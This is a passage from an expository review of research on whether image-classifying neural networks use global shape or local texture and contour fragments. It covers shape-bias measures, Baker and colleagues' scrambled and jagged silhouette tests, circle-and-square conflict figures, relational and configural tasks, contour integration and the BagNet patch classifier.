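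The method had less effect on a vision transformer trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset and then on ImageNet. Retraining its last layer on both datasets raised shape bias from 36% to 39.9%, and accuracy on images with noise, blur and other corruptions from 49.7% to 52%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also cite the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both datasets and then on ImageNet alone. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's, but it did better on object segmentation after further training. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that it had learned better shape features and that its last layer gave more weight to texture. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with frozen features, because the later ImageNet training may also have changed the network's hidden layers.

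Later work has mostly developed the method for other misleading cues. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialized methods for several such problems. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set of images by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the new images differ from the old ones, so retraining only the readout may not correct every bias.

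### Whether the bias lies in the features or the readout

Hermann and colleagues ran the counterpart to this experiment on AlexNet. They trained a linear readout from the last convolutional stage on ImageNet, and it stayed texture-biased, with a shape bias of 33.2%. When the hidden layers had instead learned their features through exemplar training, the shape bias was 31.7%.

Shape bias was 51.1% for features trained to predict image rotation. The readouts were trained on the same photographs and labels, so the difference comes from the features. As with ResNet-50, most of the difference reflects a weaker response to texture, since texture match fell from 36.5% to 19.7% while shape match rose only from 18.2% to 20.6%.

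Shape bias therefore depends on both the features and the readout in real networks, as it does in the two-feature example. A readout trained on photographs uses texture because texture predicts the class in photographs and is prominent in the features.

A readout could extract more from ImageNet features than the 34.0% for stylized images suggests. Stylized-ImageNet replaces an elephant's skin with the style of a painting, so a readout trained on it learns to ignore paint strokes. Cue-conflict images contain a different kind of misleading texture, such as elephant skin on a cat. This is rare in Stylized-ImageNet, so the readout gets little training in ignoring it. Hermann and colleagues' probes, which were trained on cue-conflict images, classified most shapes correctly, though they used unpooled activations. Training the whole network on stylized images can avoid the problem differently,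 by making the hidden layers respond less to skin and fur.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is still better for achieving the highest possible shape bias. Their experiment also does not show whether the new readout used global shape or only gave more weight to local contour fragments.

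## Silhouettes with scrambled parts and jagged edges

A black silhouette has no surface markings, so a network that names one must be using something about its outline. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that ImageNet-trained networks could name many silhouettes, and concluded that the networks had learned abstract shape representations similar to people's. Baker and colleagues obtained a similar result two years later, but after altering the silhouettes they concluded that the networks respond to pieces of contour and not to the shape of the whole object.

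### Evidence for human-like shape sensitivity

Kubilius and colleagues tested VGG-19, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a near copy of AlexNet) on 61 drawings of everyday objects, each shown in colour, in grey and as a silhouette. The networks named 80% to 90% of the coloured drawings. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for grey drawings and by another 30 for silhouettes, to roughly 40%. People saw each image for a tenth of a second. They also did worst on silhouettes, but the networks were about 20% worse than people.

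The networks had an advantage in this comparison because they chose among 61 labels, whereas people chose from 657 names. Guessing among 61 labels would succeed 1.6% of the time. But people could give a general answer, such as "bird" for a peacock. Some of the networks' wrong answers were similar in shape to the correct object, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others were not, such as "whistle" for a lion.

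The other experiments compared similarity judgments. One used nine invented solid forms that were spiky, smooth or cube-like, and tall, square or wide. People grouped them by spikiness or smoothness and mostly disregarded proportions. The networks' output layers grouped them in much the same way, while simpler models that compared pixels or edge responses grouped them by proportions. The networks also matched people's similarity judgments for 36 letters from invented alphabets. In a test with simple solids, the networks, like people, usually treated a change such as parallel edges becoming converging ones as larger than a change in proportions of at least the same physical size.

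Kubilius and colleagues note that a trained classifier could sort the nine forms into spiky, smooth and cube-like from even a single layer of edge filters, but the similarities between that layer's responses to the forms don't follow those groups. Their claim is about which differences are prominent in a network, rather than which ones a probe could detect. Hermann and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test also measures prominence, but Kubilius and colleagues' images had no misleading texture to compete with shape.

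These results don't distinguish sensitivity to global shape from sensitivity to local contour fragments. Spikiness and smoothness are local properties, while the ratio of height to width, which the networks mostly disregarded, is global. A network that responded only to contour fragments would group the nine forms in the same way. People also grouped them this way, so a network's agreement with people on these forms is not evidence that it is sensitive to global shape. The silhouettes have a similar problem, since a few thin parallel tubes may be enough to identify a trombone.

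### Silhouettes with another object's texture

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes, 20 of artifacts and 20 of animals, with the surface of a different object. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with a zebra's stripes. Unlike style-transfer images, these had a sharp outline and a plain background. The researchers tested only VGG-19, which classified the images using all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

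VGG-19's top prediction was the shape class for five images, the texture class for four and another class for the remaining 31. By the usual formula, its shape bias would be 5/9, or 56%, so it would count as shape-biased, but a ratio based on only nine images means little. Baker and colleagues instead compared how the network ranked the shape and texture labels.

| VGG-19's answers | 20 artifacts | 20 animals |
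|---|---|---|
| Shape class was the first choice | 5 | 0 |
| Shape class was in the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture class was in the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Shape class ranked above texture class | 14 | 3 |
| Average rank of the shape class | 87 | 331 |
| Average rank of the texture class | 250 | 65 |

People named all of these shapes in pilot tests. On average, the network ranked the correct shape 209th out of 1,000, and some of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Its top three choices for an airplane with an otter's fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

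Baker and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference between artifacts and animals. Sofas come in many fabrics but leopards all have similar fur, so the network may have learned to rely less on texture for artifacts. An animal's outline also changes as it moves, which could make the outline less useful in training. Or the network may respond only to local contour fragments, which tend to distinguish artifacts better than they distinguish animals. The claw of a hammer sets it apart from other tools with a shaft, whereas many four-legged animals differ mainly in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

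Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) later wrote in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* that the networks in this experiment classified by texture when texture and shape conflicted. That is too strong, because although VGG-19 ranked the texture above the shape for 23 of the 40 images, it rarely chose either, and for artifacts it usually ranked the shape higher.

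### Glass figurines, outlines and plain silhouettes

The next three experiments removed the misleading texture to test whether shape information was latent in the networks. Baker and colleagues used both AlexNet and VGG-19, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the five most probable.

| Images | Number | Correct, VGG-19 | Correct, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 | 0 |
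| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 20 | 15 |

Neither network's first choice was correct for any figurine or outline. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask". One of its two successes was a grand piano, but it failed on all five other glass pianos the researchers then tried. For the outlines, VGG-19's first or second choice was "envelope" 14 times, probably because white paper with thin black marks looks like an envelope.

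Baker and colleagues concluded that shape was hardly accessible in these images, but one of their tests was too strict. For each figurine, they compared the probability of the correct label with the average probability of the nine other labels in its group (animals or artifacts). They expected a network with no sensitivity to shape to favour the correct label half the time. That would be true if probabilities were spread evenly around their average, but a network usually gives most of the probability to a few classes. If it gave one label 9% and the nine others 0.1% each, regardless of the image, only the first label would exceed the average of the others, so the correct label would do so for one figurine in ten.

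The correct label scored above the average of the other labels for five of the ten glass artifacts and three of the ten glass animals. With outlines, which were compared against 19 other labels, it did so for 10 of 20 artifacts and 12 of 20 animals. These counts could reflect a weak sensitivity to shape. The correct label's average rank was 163 for figurines and 328 for outlines, both better than the 500 or so expected from a random ordering, but a network that ranks the correct label 328th is still far from recognizing the drawing.

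VGG-19's first choice was correct for 12 of the 40 silhouettes (30%), close to the result of Kubilius and colleagues, with 1,000 labels to choose from instead of 61. Performance depended heavily on colour, which has no bearing on shape. The network got only seven silhouettes right when they were white on black, and nine when they were red on white. When Baker and colleagues drew only the outlines of the 40 silhouettes, it got three right, though the contours were the same.

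One possible reason is that an outline has the same blank surface on both sides. People take the enclosed area to be the object, but a network may respond to the black line as if it were a thin object, which would explain answers such as "hook" and "safety pin". Glass figurines have the opposite problem, because reflections create many edges inside the object. Baker and colleagues suspect that an ordinary network cannot treat an object's boundary differently from any other edge. If so, silhouettes are easier because their only edge is the boundary.

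Baker and colleagues based their "local contour feature hypothesis" on the networks' errors on silhouettes. It holds that the networks classify by short pieces of contour and disregard how the pieces fit together. One silhouette showed a bear with its outline simplified to mostly straight lines, much like Attneave's cat. People recognized it at once, but VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03%, and its top five answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". These objects have straight edges, which real bears lack, but none is shaped like a bear. The network also labelled an electric guitar "shovel" and "assault rifle".

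### The test with six silhouettes

Baker and colleagues tested the hypothesis with silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, all of which VGG-19 had classified correctly by the top-five criterion. In one version of each silhouette, they rearranged the parts, which changed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In another, they kept the global shape and added small sawteeth all along the edge to change the local contours.

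One group of ten students saw the scrambled versions, mixed with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects, and a second group of ten saw the jagged versions. Both groups wrote down what each image showed after seeing it for one second, then repeated the test with no time limit.

| Version | VGG-19, correct in top five | VGG-19, average probability of the correct label (intact = 100) | People, one second | People, no time limit |
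|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled parts | 5 of 6 | 44 | 28% | 37% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 2 | 92% | 97% |

The 28% figure is the average of the published results for each object. It also appears in the paper's abstract, although the main text gives 23%. People named 97% of the intact silhouettes after one second. VGG-19's only error on the scrambled images was missing "shirt", though its top five answers included "sweatshirt". On the jagged images, it often answered "poodle", "curly-coated retriever" or "Scotch terrier", regardless of the object's shape.

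Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. One alteration harms people but not the network, and the other harms the network but not people. Suppose a classifier computes the score for a class by adding up evidence from contour fragments,

score(c) = e(c, f₁) + e(c, f₂) + … + e(c, fₙ),

where e(c, f) is the evidence that fragment f provides for class c. Moving the fragments around changes the order of the terms but not the sum. Adding teeth replaces every f with a different fragment, so the sum can change completely. A classifier that used the positions of the parts relative to each other would do the reverse, because scrambling changes those positions a great deal and small teeth hardly move the outline.

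The network kept its answers when the silhouettes' parts were scrambled but failed when their edges were jagged. The first result alone might mean that it tolerated alterations in general, and the second alone might mean that it failed on anything unfamiliar. Together, the results rule out both explanations.

VGG-19's architecture would have allowed it to learn that a hammer's claw belongs at the end of the shaft, because its fully connected layers, like AlexNet's, have separate weights for each position in the last feature maps. Training on ImageNet evidently did little to encourage this.

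The scrambled images kept pieces much larger than short edge fragments. A unit that responded to a camel's whole leg or to the body of a violin would respond nearly as strongly after the parts moved. The experiment shows that VGG-19's labels depended little on the arrangement of these parts, but it doesn't show that the network used only very short fragments. Scrambling also cut the average probability of the correct label by more than half. Some of that drop may come from damage to the contours where the researchers cut the objects, and some from a modest sensitivity to arrangement.

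### Animals with one half turned around

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, compared people with several kinds of network on a set of animal silhouettes and on a second version that disrupted each animal's arrangement but preserved its local features. To make the second version, they divided each silhouette horizontally, rotated one half and reattached it, according to Samet (2025) in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*. Elder calls the results "Frankensteins" in York University's *Study* (2022), a press statement about the paper. The data Baker (2022) published in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* also include a fragmented version, so the researchers could compare the recombined animals with both whole and broken-up ones.

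People recognized the recombined animals significantly less often than the whole ones, but the change did not impair the networks' recognition. Baker and Elder also tried changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more like the brain, but none made the networks sensitive to how the parts were arranged. None of the networks could accurately predict how people would respond on individual trials either. Baker and Elder speculate that networks would need training on a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

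This experiment complements the test with six silhouettes. Five of those silhouettes showed man-made objects, which a single part can identify, whereas the animals in Baker and colleagues' earlier tests had been hard to tell apart by their local contours. Reattaching the halves also keeps the contour smooth, so the result doesn't depend on jagged edges.

This test covers only a narrow kind of arrangement, however, because each half stays whole. The lower half of a horse still has the right number of legs, correctly spaced, and the upper half may still show how the head joins the neck. A network could recognize the animal from relations within one half, which requires more than adding up short fragments. The result shows only that the answers of the tested networks did not depend much on how the two halves fit together.

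Samet's own experiment supports the idea that people process local and configural shape separately. He recorded electrical brain activity while people looked at silhouettes that differed in one or the other. Local differences produced a brief response at the back of the head, and configural differences produced a more sustained response over the right temporal cortex. Samet uses "global shape" for the outer contour only and "configural shape" for the relations between parts, but turning half of an animal around changes both.

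### How far the evidence goes

The test used only six silhouettes. VGG-19 classified the scrambled version correctly and the jagged version incorrectly for five of them, and it failed on both versions of the sixth, a shirt. If the two alterations were equally harmful, all five differences would go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The average probabilities are more convincing, since the correct label was 26 times as probable on the scrambled images as on the jagged ones. But the six objects were not a random sample, so it is hard to say how often the pattern would hold for other silhouettes.

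The researchers also chose only silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognized, which was reasonable because scrambling an image that the network fails on would reveal nothing. If the network used global shape for any silhouettes, some of those should have been among its successes. But the researchers partly chose which successes to use, and objects with a distinctive part, such as a hammer, are most likely to be recognized after scrambling. The selection would also tend to make both altered versions look worse than the originals, because some labels may only just have made the top five. This strengthens the evidence from the network's success on scrambled images and weakens the evidence from its failure on jagged ones.

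Each person gave one free answer, while the network gave five from a fixed list with no option for "none of these". Every participant remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of the original class, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. Declining to call a scrambled hammer a hammer is sensible, but it counted as an error. Given unlimited time, people named the scrambled violin 80% of the time and the camel 60%, but never the hammer. The 28% therefore probably understates how well people recognize parts, but rearranging the parts still did not impair the network to a comparable degree.

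The failures on unfamiliar images are weaker evidence than the successes. Changing black silhouettes to white on black reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to 7 without changing their contours, so a network can fail on an image for reasons unrelated to shape. Figurines and outlines are just as unlike ordinary photographs, and Kubilius and colleagues suggested that exposure to cartoons and drawings might fix some of their networks' errors. The scrambling result is much less open to this objection, because VGG-19 still labeled the scrambled images correctly even though they were no more familiar than the originals.

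The jagged edges are more of a problem because they remove the original contour fragments but also add hundreds of short, high-contrast edges in new orientations. The dog breeds among VGG-19's answers suggest that the teeth resembled curly fur. If so, the network may have had some information about the hammer's global shape that the furry border outweighed. Varying the size of the teeth could help to separate the two effects. The network also failed to recognize the straight-edged bear, which has no teeth, but that is one image of an animal, and VGG-19 recognized only 7 of the 20 animal silhouettes. Later tests that trained networks to tell circles from squares, summarized by Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, offer better evidence.

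These limits matter most for the strongest claims. The abstract says that networks "have no access to global object shapes", and the conclusion says that they do not appear to represent global shape at all. But the experiments recorded only the networks' outputs, so they support the title's claim, that these networks do not classify by global shape, much better than they support a claim about what the hidden layers contain.

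AlexNet and VGG-19 date from 2012 and 2014, and the most important experiment used only VGG-19. Baker and Elder's results extend the finding to more recent kinds of network. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found a related difference between people and most networks. It tested 50 people and over 1,000 networks on colour images, contour drawings and contours broken up to varying degrees. On the broken contours, most of the networks did barely better than chance, and only those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

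Broken contours keep the arrangement of an object but remove the continuity of its edges, so this test is closer to the jagged silhouettes than to the scrambled ones. Like the silhouettes, a row of dashes looks nothing like a photograph, which weakens the test. Doshi and colleagues' anagram test reduces this problem by building images of different objects from the same set of pieces.

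## Retraining networks to recognise global shape

Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 could still name silhouettes after their parts had been scrambled. The network's hidden layers may encode how the parts are arranged while its final layer ignores this information. Alternatively, the network may be able to learn arrangement from other images but not need it for ImageNet, or its architecture may be unable to represent arrangement at all. Retraining helps to separate these explanations. Replacing the final layer and training only that layer on a new task shows what the existing features can support. Training every layer shows what the network can learn from that starting point and those images.

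### Circles built from corners

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, replaced AlexNet's 1,000 outputs with "circle" and "square". They used 16,000 outline drawings of many sizes and held out a fifth for validation. The validation error was 1.7% when they retrained only the last layer and 1.0% when they retrained every layer. VGG-19 had an error of 2.3% with only its last layer retrained.

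These results don't show which property the networks used. A circle is curved everywhere, while a square has straight edges and right angles, so a short stretch of outline can be enough to tell them apart. The researchers therefore drew eight figures whose local features conflicted with their overall shape. Four were squares with edges built from half-circles, and four were circles with outlines built from half-squares.

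AlexNet classified six of the eight images by their local pieces rather than their global shape. It labelled all four squares as circles and the two large circles as squares, mostly with close to 100% confidence. It classified only the two small circles by their global shape, perhaps because their corners were too small for its filters to register. Allowing every layer to train changed none of the eight answers, and VGG-19 gave the same answers. AlexNet also classified a square with its corners removed as a square, so it needed only the straight edges, not the right angles.

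The equal performance of the two methods is weak evidence about the architecture. Training with all layers free lasted 1,620 steps of 32 images, or about four passes through the training set. The network could already answer almost perfectly from local pieces, so gradient descent could reduce the error only slightly by learning other features.

Baker and colleagues also looked for global shape in AlexNet's hidden layers by correlating its activations for pairs of figures. In the second layer, the most similar pair was an ordinary circle and a circle built from corners. They considered whether the network extracts global shape but gives it little weight in the decision, a gap between representation and readout like the one the shape probes suggested. But the two figures also cover much the same pixels. In the later hidden layers, the most similar pair was the circle built from corners and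 the square built from curves, which differ in both their pieces and their overall shape. When the researchers added a small circle and a small square to the comparison, activations correlated most for figures of similar size. The correlations therefore provide little evidence for or against a representation of global shape.

A ResNet-50 trained partly on Stylized-ImageNet did no better. After retraining, it answered "circle" for every test figure except true squares, a rectangle and a right triangle. Baker and colleagues describe this network as trained to have a shape bias, but its last stage of training used only ordinary ImageNet. According to the figure Kirichenko and colleagues cite, that stage left it no more shape-biased than an ordinary ResNet-50. The result therefore doesn't show how a strongly shape-biased network would do.

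### When the pieces stop predicting the answer

In the next experiment, the researchers built circles and squares from straight edges, squiggles, clouds or stars. Each kind of element appeared in 1,369 circles and 1,369 squares, so the element no longer predicted the label. AlexNet reached 99.95% accuracy when only its last layer was trained and 100% when all layers were.

After retraining, AlexNet matched the global shape for six of the eight conflict figures, up from two. It got all four circles and two of the four squares right. VGG-19 improved less, from two to four. AlexNet performed almost identically whether or not its hidden layers could change, so new weights on its existing features were enough to change its decisions, as with last-layer retraining on stylized images.

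Baker and colleagues doubted that global shape was latent in the ImageNet features, although this looks like evidence that it was. They ran three more tests on the retrained AlexNet.

The researchers cut up the four figures for which the network's answer had switched from local to global, so that the pieces no longer formed a circle or a square. The network gave the same answers with about the same confidence. Because its two outputs must add up to 100%, they could hide a loss of evidence, so the researchers also compared the raw scores before they were converted to percentages and found no reliable difference. Four figures are a small sample, but a network that depended on the complete outline should have been much less certain.

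The network classified a circle made of fewer, larger corners as a square with 84.6% confidence, although it had classified every circle made of smaller corners as a circle.

In the remaining test, short lines lay along an invisible circle or square, each at a random angle. The network got 1,350 of 1,369 circles right but only 59 of 1,369 squares, because it answered "circle" 97% of the time. The paper reports 59.3% accuracy, but 1,409 correct answers out of 2,738 is 51.5%. It also gives the number of images as 2,378, apparently with two digits swapped. In the training figures, neighbouring elements had always differed in angle by 12 to 60 degrees on a circle and by 0 or 90 on a square. Random lines rarely differ by exactly 0 or 90 degrees, so a network that relied on that cue would seldom answer "square".

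Baker and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on coarser filters, which blur small elements into a smooth piece of contour. Suppose a filter responds to the average direction of an outline over 40 pixels. It would respond to a string of 5-pixel corners along an arc as if they were a gentle curve, but it would still detect a 60-pixel corner. A network relying on such filters would give the right answer on most of the conflict figures and on cut-up versions with large enough pieces, but not on a circle built from very large corners. This explanation fits all of these results, though the evidence for the last one is a single image.

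### What this means for shape probes

Retraining only the last layer of a network is the same as training a linear probe. In the first experiment, the retrained classifier relied mostly on fragments, yet it reached 98.3% accuracy on new images, so shape was decodable by the usual standard. The new images could not reveal the reliance on fragments because they came from the same collection, and their fragments also agreed with their shapes.

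Hermann and colleagues' probes have the same problem, with 16 categories instead of two. Their control with 17-pixel patches covers only very small fragments, and the coarse filters here could be several times that size.

Even a conflict test can be misleading. Six correct answers out of eight would have looked like recognition of global shape if the researchers had stopped there. Each test can rule out reliance on fragments only up to the size of the pieces in its figures, so a probe needs test images with large pieces, or with the same pieces in every class.

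### Relations between shapes

Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks' difficulty with global shape was part of a wider difficulty with relations. They retrained ImageNet-trained networks on three tasks. The first was to decide whether two irregular closed shapes were the same, regardless of size and position. The second was to decide whether a red dot lay inside the only closed contour among open ones. The third was to decide whether a polygon marked with a red dot had more sides than a second polygon, where each had three to five sides.

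The table compares accuracy on validation images, drawn like the training ones, with accuracy on new kinds of shape. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Network, layers retrained | Validation images | New kinds of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | AlexNet, last | 54.4% | Not tested |
| Same or different | AlexNet, all | 82.2% | 50% to 58% |
| Same or different | ResNet-50, all | 56.0% | 45% to 50% |
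| Inside or outside | AlexNet, last | 51.0% | Not tested |
| Inside or outside | AlexNet, all | 74.0% | 57% to 65% |
| Inside or outside | ResNet-50, all | 99.8% | 60% to 77% |
| More or fewer sides | AlexNet, last | 84.4% | 51% |
| More or fewer sides | AlexNet, all | 99.7% | 50% |
| More or fewer sides | ResNet-50, all | 100% | 50% |

(The paper's abstract attaches the 82.2% to last-layer training, but the experiment itself gives 54.4% for that condition.)

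Two of the three relations were barely accessible from ImageNet features. The networks could learn all three to some extent when all their layers were retrained, but little of what they learned generalised. The polygon task shows how a network can succeed without learning the relation. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet relied on the angles near the dot, since a regular pentagon has angles of 108 degrees and an equilateral triangle has angles of 60. The new polygons had six, eight or ten sides, so their angles were wider than any in training. A network that answered "more" whenever the angles near the dot were wide would answer "more" for every new polygon, as the network with all layers retrained did.

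Some learning did carry over to new shapes. A test with 60 images has a standard error of about 6.5 points at chance, so AlexNet's 58% on new irregular shapes may be luck, but ResNet-50's 76.7% on new closed contours is not. ResNet-50 had learned something about enclosure that held for some unfamiliar contours. It did much worse on squares and very large contours, which suggests that it had learned a partial substitute for enclosure.

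People saw 150 of the training images for half a second each, with feedback but no explanation of the rule. The six students in the same-different experiment reached about 90% accuracy, which did not fall significantly on new shapes. The six in the enclosure experiment also generalised the rule. The polygon task was harder for the twelve people who tried it, and one of them learned the training images but did poorly on new polygons, much as the networks did.

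The comparison favours people in one respect, because they already knew what "same" and "inside" mean. The networks were also trained on only 20 different shapes in the same-different task, in thousands of positions and sizes, so they could do fairly well by learning those 20. Baker and colleagues expect that more varied training would help only with shapes that resemble the training ones, but they did not test this by varying the number of shapes.

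### Patterns of letters

Baker, Lu and colleagues had suspected that feedforward networks, in which information passes only from input to output, will not learn the arrangement of parts if any local contour information is enough for the task. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, used a configural task in which every class contained the same four handwritten letters, L, R, N and M, in different places on a five-by-five grid. A network therefore could not tell the classes apart by recognizing letters alone. In their local task, the classes had different letters in the same arrangement.

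They made 24 classes for each task, trained the network on 4 to 20 of them, and tested it on four it had never seen. In each test trial, the network received a rotated or shrunken pattern and one example of each of four classes, so chance accuracy was 25%. Its answer was the class of the example whose representation was nearest to the pattern's. Like the nearest-neighbour test on cue-conflict images, this test is stricter than a probe.

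Networks trained on only four classes did poorly on new arrangements. Accuracy rose quickly as the number of classes grew, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. The variety of classes therefore mattered apart from the amount of data, so the same-different task's use of 20 shapes looks like a more serious limitation. When the researchers replaced the letters with new ones (A, C, E and F), accuracy on arrangements barely changed, while accuracy on the local task fell considerably.

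In a further task, both the letters and the arrangement identified the class. Networks trained on it did much better afterwards when only the arrangement distinguished the classes than when only the letters did. To see where this preference arose, Jang and colleagues found the 20 images that most excited each unit of a ResNet-50 and measured how consistently they came from one of four categories:

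sensitivity = 1 − H / log₂ 4,

where H is the entropy of the categories among the 20 images, in bits. If all 20 come from one category, H is 0 and sensitivity is 1. If they split evenly between two, H is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5. Calculated separately for letters and for arrangements, sensitivity favoured letters in early layers and arrangements in later ones.

The experimental design may partly explain the preference for arrangement, because the handwritten letters varied from one example to the next while the grid positions were exact. When the researchers moved the letters slightly to check this, the networks relied on arrangement a little less but still used it. Four networks with recurrent connections, which feed activity back through the layers, behaved like the three without them. After training on the combined task, an ImageNet-trained vision transformer favoured arrangement more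 strongly than a comparable ResNet-50 trained on the same task.

Training on faces had a similar effect. Networks trained on photographs of faces at various sizes and angles were better at distinguishing computer-generated faces that differed in the spacing of their features than faces that differed in the features themselves. Networks trained on ImageNet categories showed no such advantage, which agrees with earlier evidence that ImageNet training doesn't encourage sensitivity to arrangement. When the training faces were all upright and full-size, the advantage held for test faces of other sizes but not for rotated ones.

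Baker and colleagues could object that a filter covering the whole pattern might detect four blobs in particular places, whatever letters formed them, which would explain why new letters made so little difference. But the test arrangements were also new, so the networks had learned a way to compare arrangements, not just a list of them. This counts as sensitivity to global shape in the sense of how parts are arranged. It is less clear that it would help a network recognise a circle in a ring of large corners, where the viewer has to ignore the parts and follow the outline they form.

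### Finding a contour among loose pieces

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, studied how separate edge elements are joined into one contour, a step that comes before recognising an outline. Each of their displays contained 256 small striped patches. In half of the displays, 12 patches lined up along a path. In the matching displays, the same 12 patches sat in the same places at random angles, so only the alignment revealed the contour. The study tested whether a linear probe on each layer of AlexNet could tell the two kinds of display apart, with chance at 50%.

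In contour detection, an untrained AlexNet never exceeded 60% accuracy at any layer. One trained on ImageNet reached at most 68%, and one whose layers were trained further on the task reached 94.3%. Many theories of human vision assume that detecting contours requires feedback or connections between neighbouring units in the same layer, and AlexNet has neither.

To check whether the network had found a shortcut, the researchers shifted the patches sideways by up to 8 pixels. This broke the smooth path but left the patches close together and at similar angles, and accuracy fell almost to chance. They also built versions of AlexNet with small receptive fields, called PinholeNets, and retrained them on the same task from the fifth convolutional layer.

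| Network | Receptive field in the fifth layer | ImageNet accuracy | Contour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| PinholeNet | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| PinholeNet | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half-trained | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |

The half-trained AlexNet was no better at ImageNet than two of the PinholeNets, but it was far better at finding contours. Wide receptive fields matter much more for finding contours than for ImageNet, which may be why ImageNet training leaves contour-finding undeveloped.

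A network trained on contours of all curvatures learned the task but did not solve it as people do. It found sharply curved paths more easily than people did, and its performance on individual displays correlated only weakly with theirs (r = 0.19). Doshi and colleagues then trained separate networks on single curvatures. Training on bends of about 20 degrees between neighbouring patches gave the best match to people, with a correlation of 0.77, close to the limit of about 0.79 set by the consistency of the human answers. The researchers had expected straight lines to give the best match.

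Finding a contour does not require recognising a global shape. The network only has to detect that each patch continues the line of the one before, and the answer does not depend on the path's overall shape. The result does weaken the argument that feedforward networks cannot relate distant parts of an image.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* suggests that large amounts of training data can also encourage contour integration. People recognise objects better from fragments that show the direction of the edge than from those that do not. Networks with the same advantage did better on the broken contours, and the advantage was larger in networks trained on more data.

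### Different standards of success

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask networks for different things.

| Study | What predicted the answer in training | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2020 | Outline and local angles together | Outlines built from conflicting pieces, or cut up | The answer depends on the whole outline |
| Baker and colleagues, 2023 | A relation, for a narrow range of shapes | Shapes of a new kind | Accuracy holds on new shapes |
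| Jang and colleagues | Only the arrangement of the letters | New arrangements and new letters, rotated or shrunk | The nearest example has the same arrangement |
| Doshi and colleagues | Only the alignment of patches | New displays, and patches shifted out of line | The network detects the path, and fails when the alignment goes |

In the circle and polygon tasks, a local cue was good enough in training, and the networks seem to have learned that cue. When only arrangement or alignment could give the answer, they learned something about it, and in Jang and colleagues' task they learned it better from more varied classes. But when letters and arrangement both identified the class, the networks relied mainly on the arrangement, even though the local cue was sufficient. I think these results make it unlikely that the architecture cannot acquire global shape, which is the strongest reading of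 the 2020 paper. Baker and colleagues did not go quite that far, and left open that another architecture or training scheme might succeed. On the other hand, Jang and colleagues did not test their networks on patterns cut into pieces or on outlines built from misleading parts, which are the tests that AlexNet failed. Their reason, a sensible one for studying robustness, is that rotation and scaling preserve the spatial relations and are common in natural viewing, whereas fragmentation destroys those relations.

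A network that learns arrangement from letters or patches may also not use it on photographs, where texture and fragments are still good cues. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, training networks to integrate contours gives them a high shape bias. But a high shape bias can come from local contours alone, so this result doesn't show whether such a network uses the whole object. In 2026, Doshi, Fel and colleagues, in *When Models See Wholes*, still considered it an open question whether any current architecture supports human-like perception of whole shapes.

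## How accurate a classifier can be when it sees only small patches

If small fragments of a photograph already predict its class, a network gains little from using the arrangement of parts. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well fragments alone predict the class by building BagNet, a network that sees ImageNet photographs only in patches up to 33 pixels wide. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of the photographs. They argued that most of ImageNet can be solved without global shape, and that ordinary networks solve it in a similar way. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

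### Counting visual words

BagNet is based on an idea from text analysis that is older than deep learning. A bag-of-words model represents a document by how often each word occurs and ignores the order. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get the same representation, but word counts are usually enough to tell a football report from a recipe.

*Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes the bag-of-features method for images. A program computes a descriptor (a list of numbers) for many small regions of the training images and groups similar descriptors into clusters, called "visual words". For a new image, it counts how many regions fall into each cluster and passes the counts to a trained classifier. The method ignores where the regions are in the image. Researchers used such methods to classify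 images, search video, locate robots and recognize textures. According to Brendel and Bethge, these models and their extensions were the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning, with a top-5 accuracy (the right label among the five most probable) of up to 75% on ImageNet.

### How BagNet works

BagNet replaces the hand-designed descriptors with ones that a deep network learns. Brendel and Bethge built it from ResNet-50 by replacing most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones. Each unit in a 3×3 convolution combines a 3×3 block of positions in the layer below, which gives ResNet-50 much of its wide view of the image. A 1×1 convolution combines only the channels at a single position, so it adds depth without widening the receptive field.

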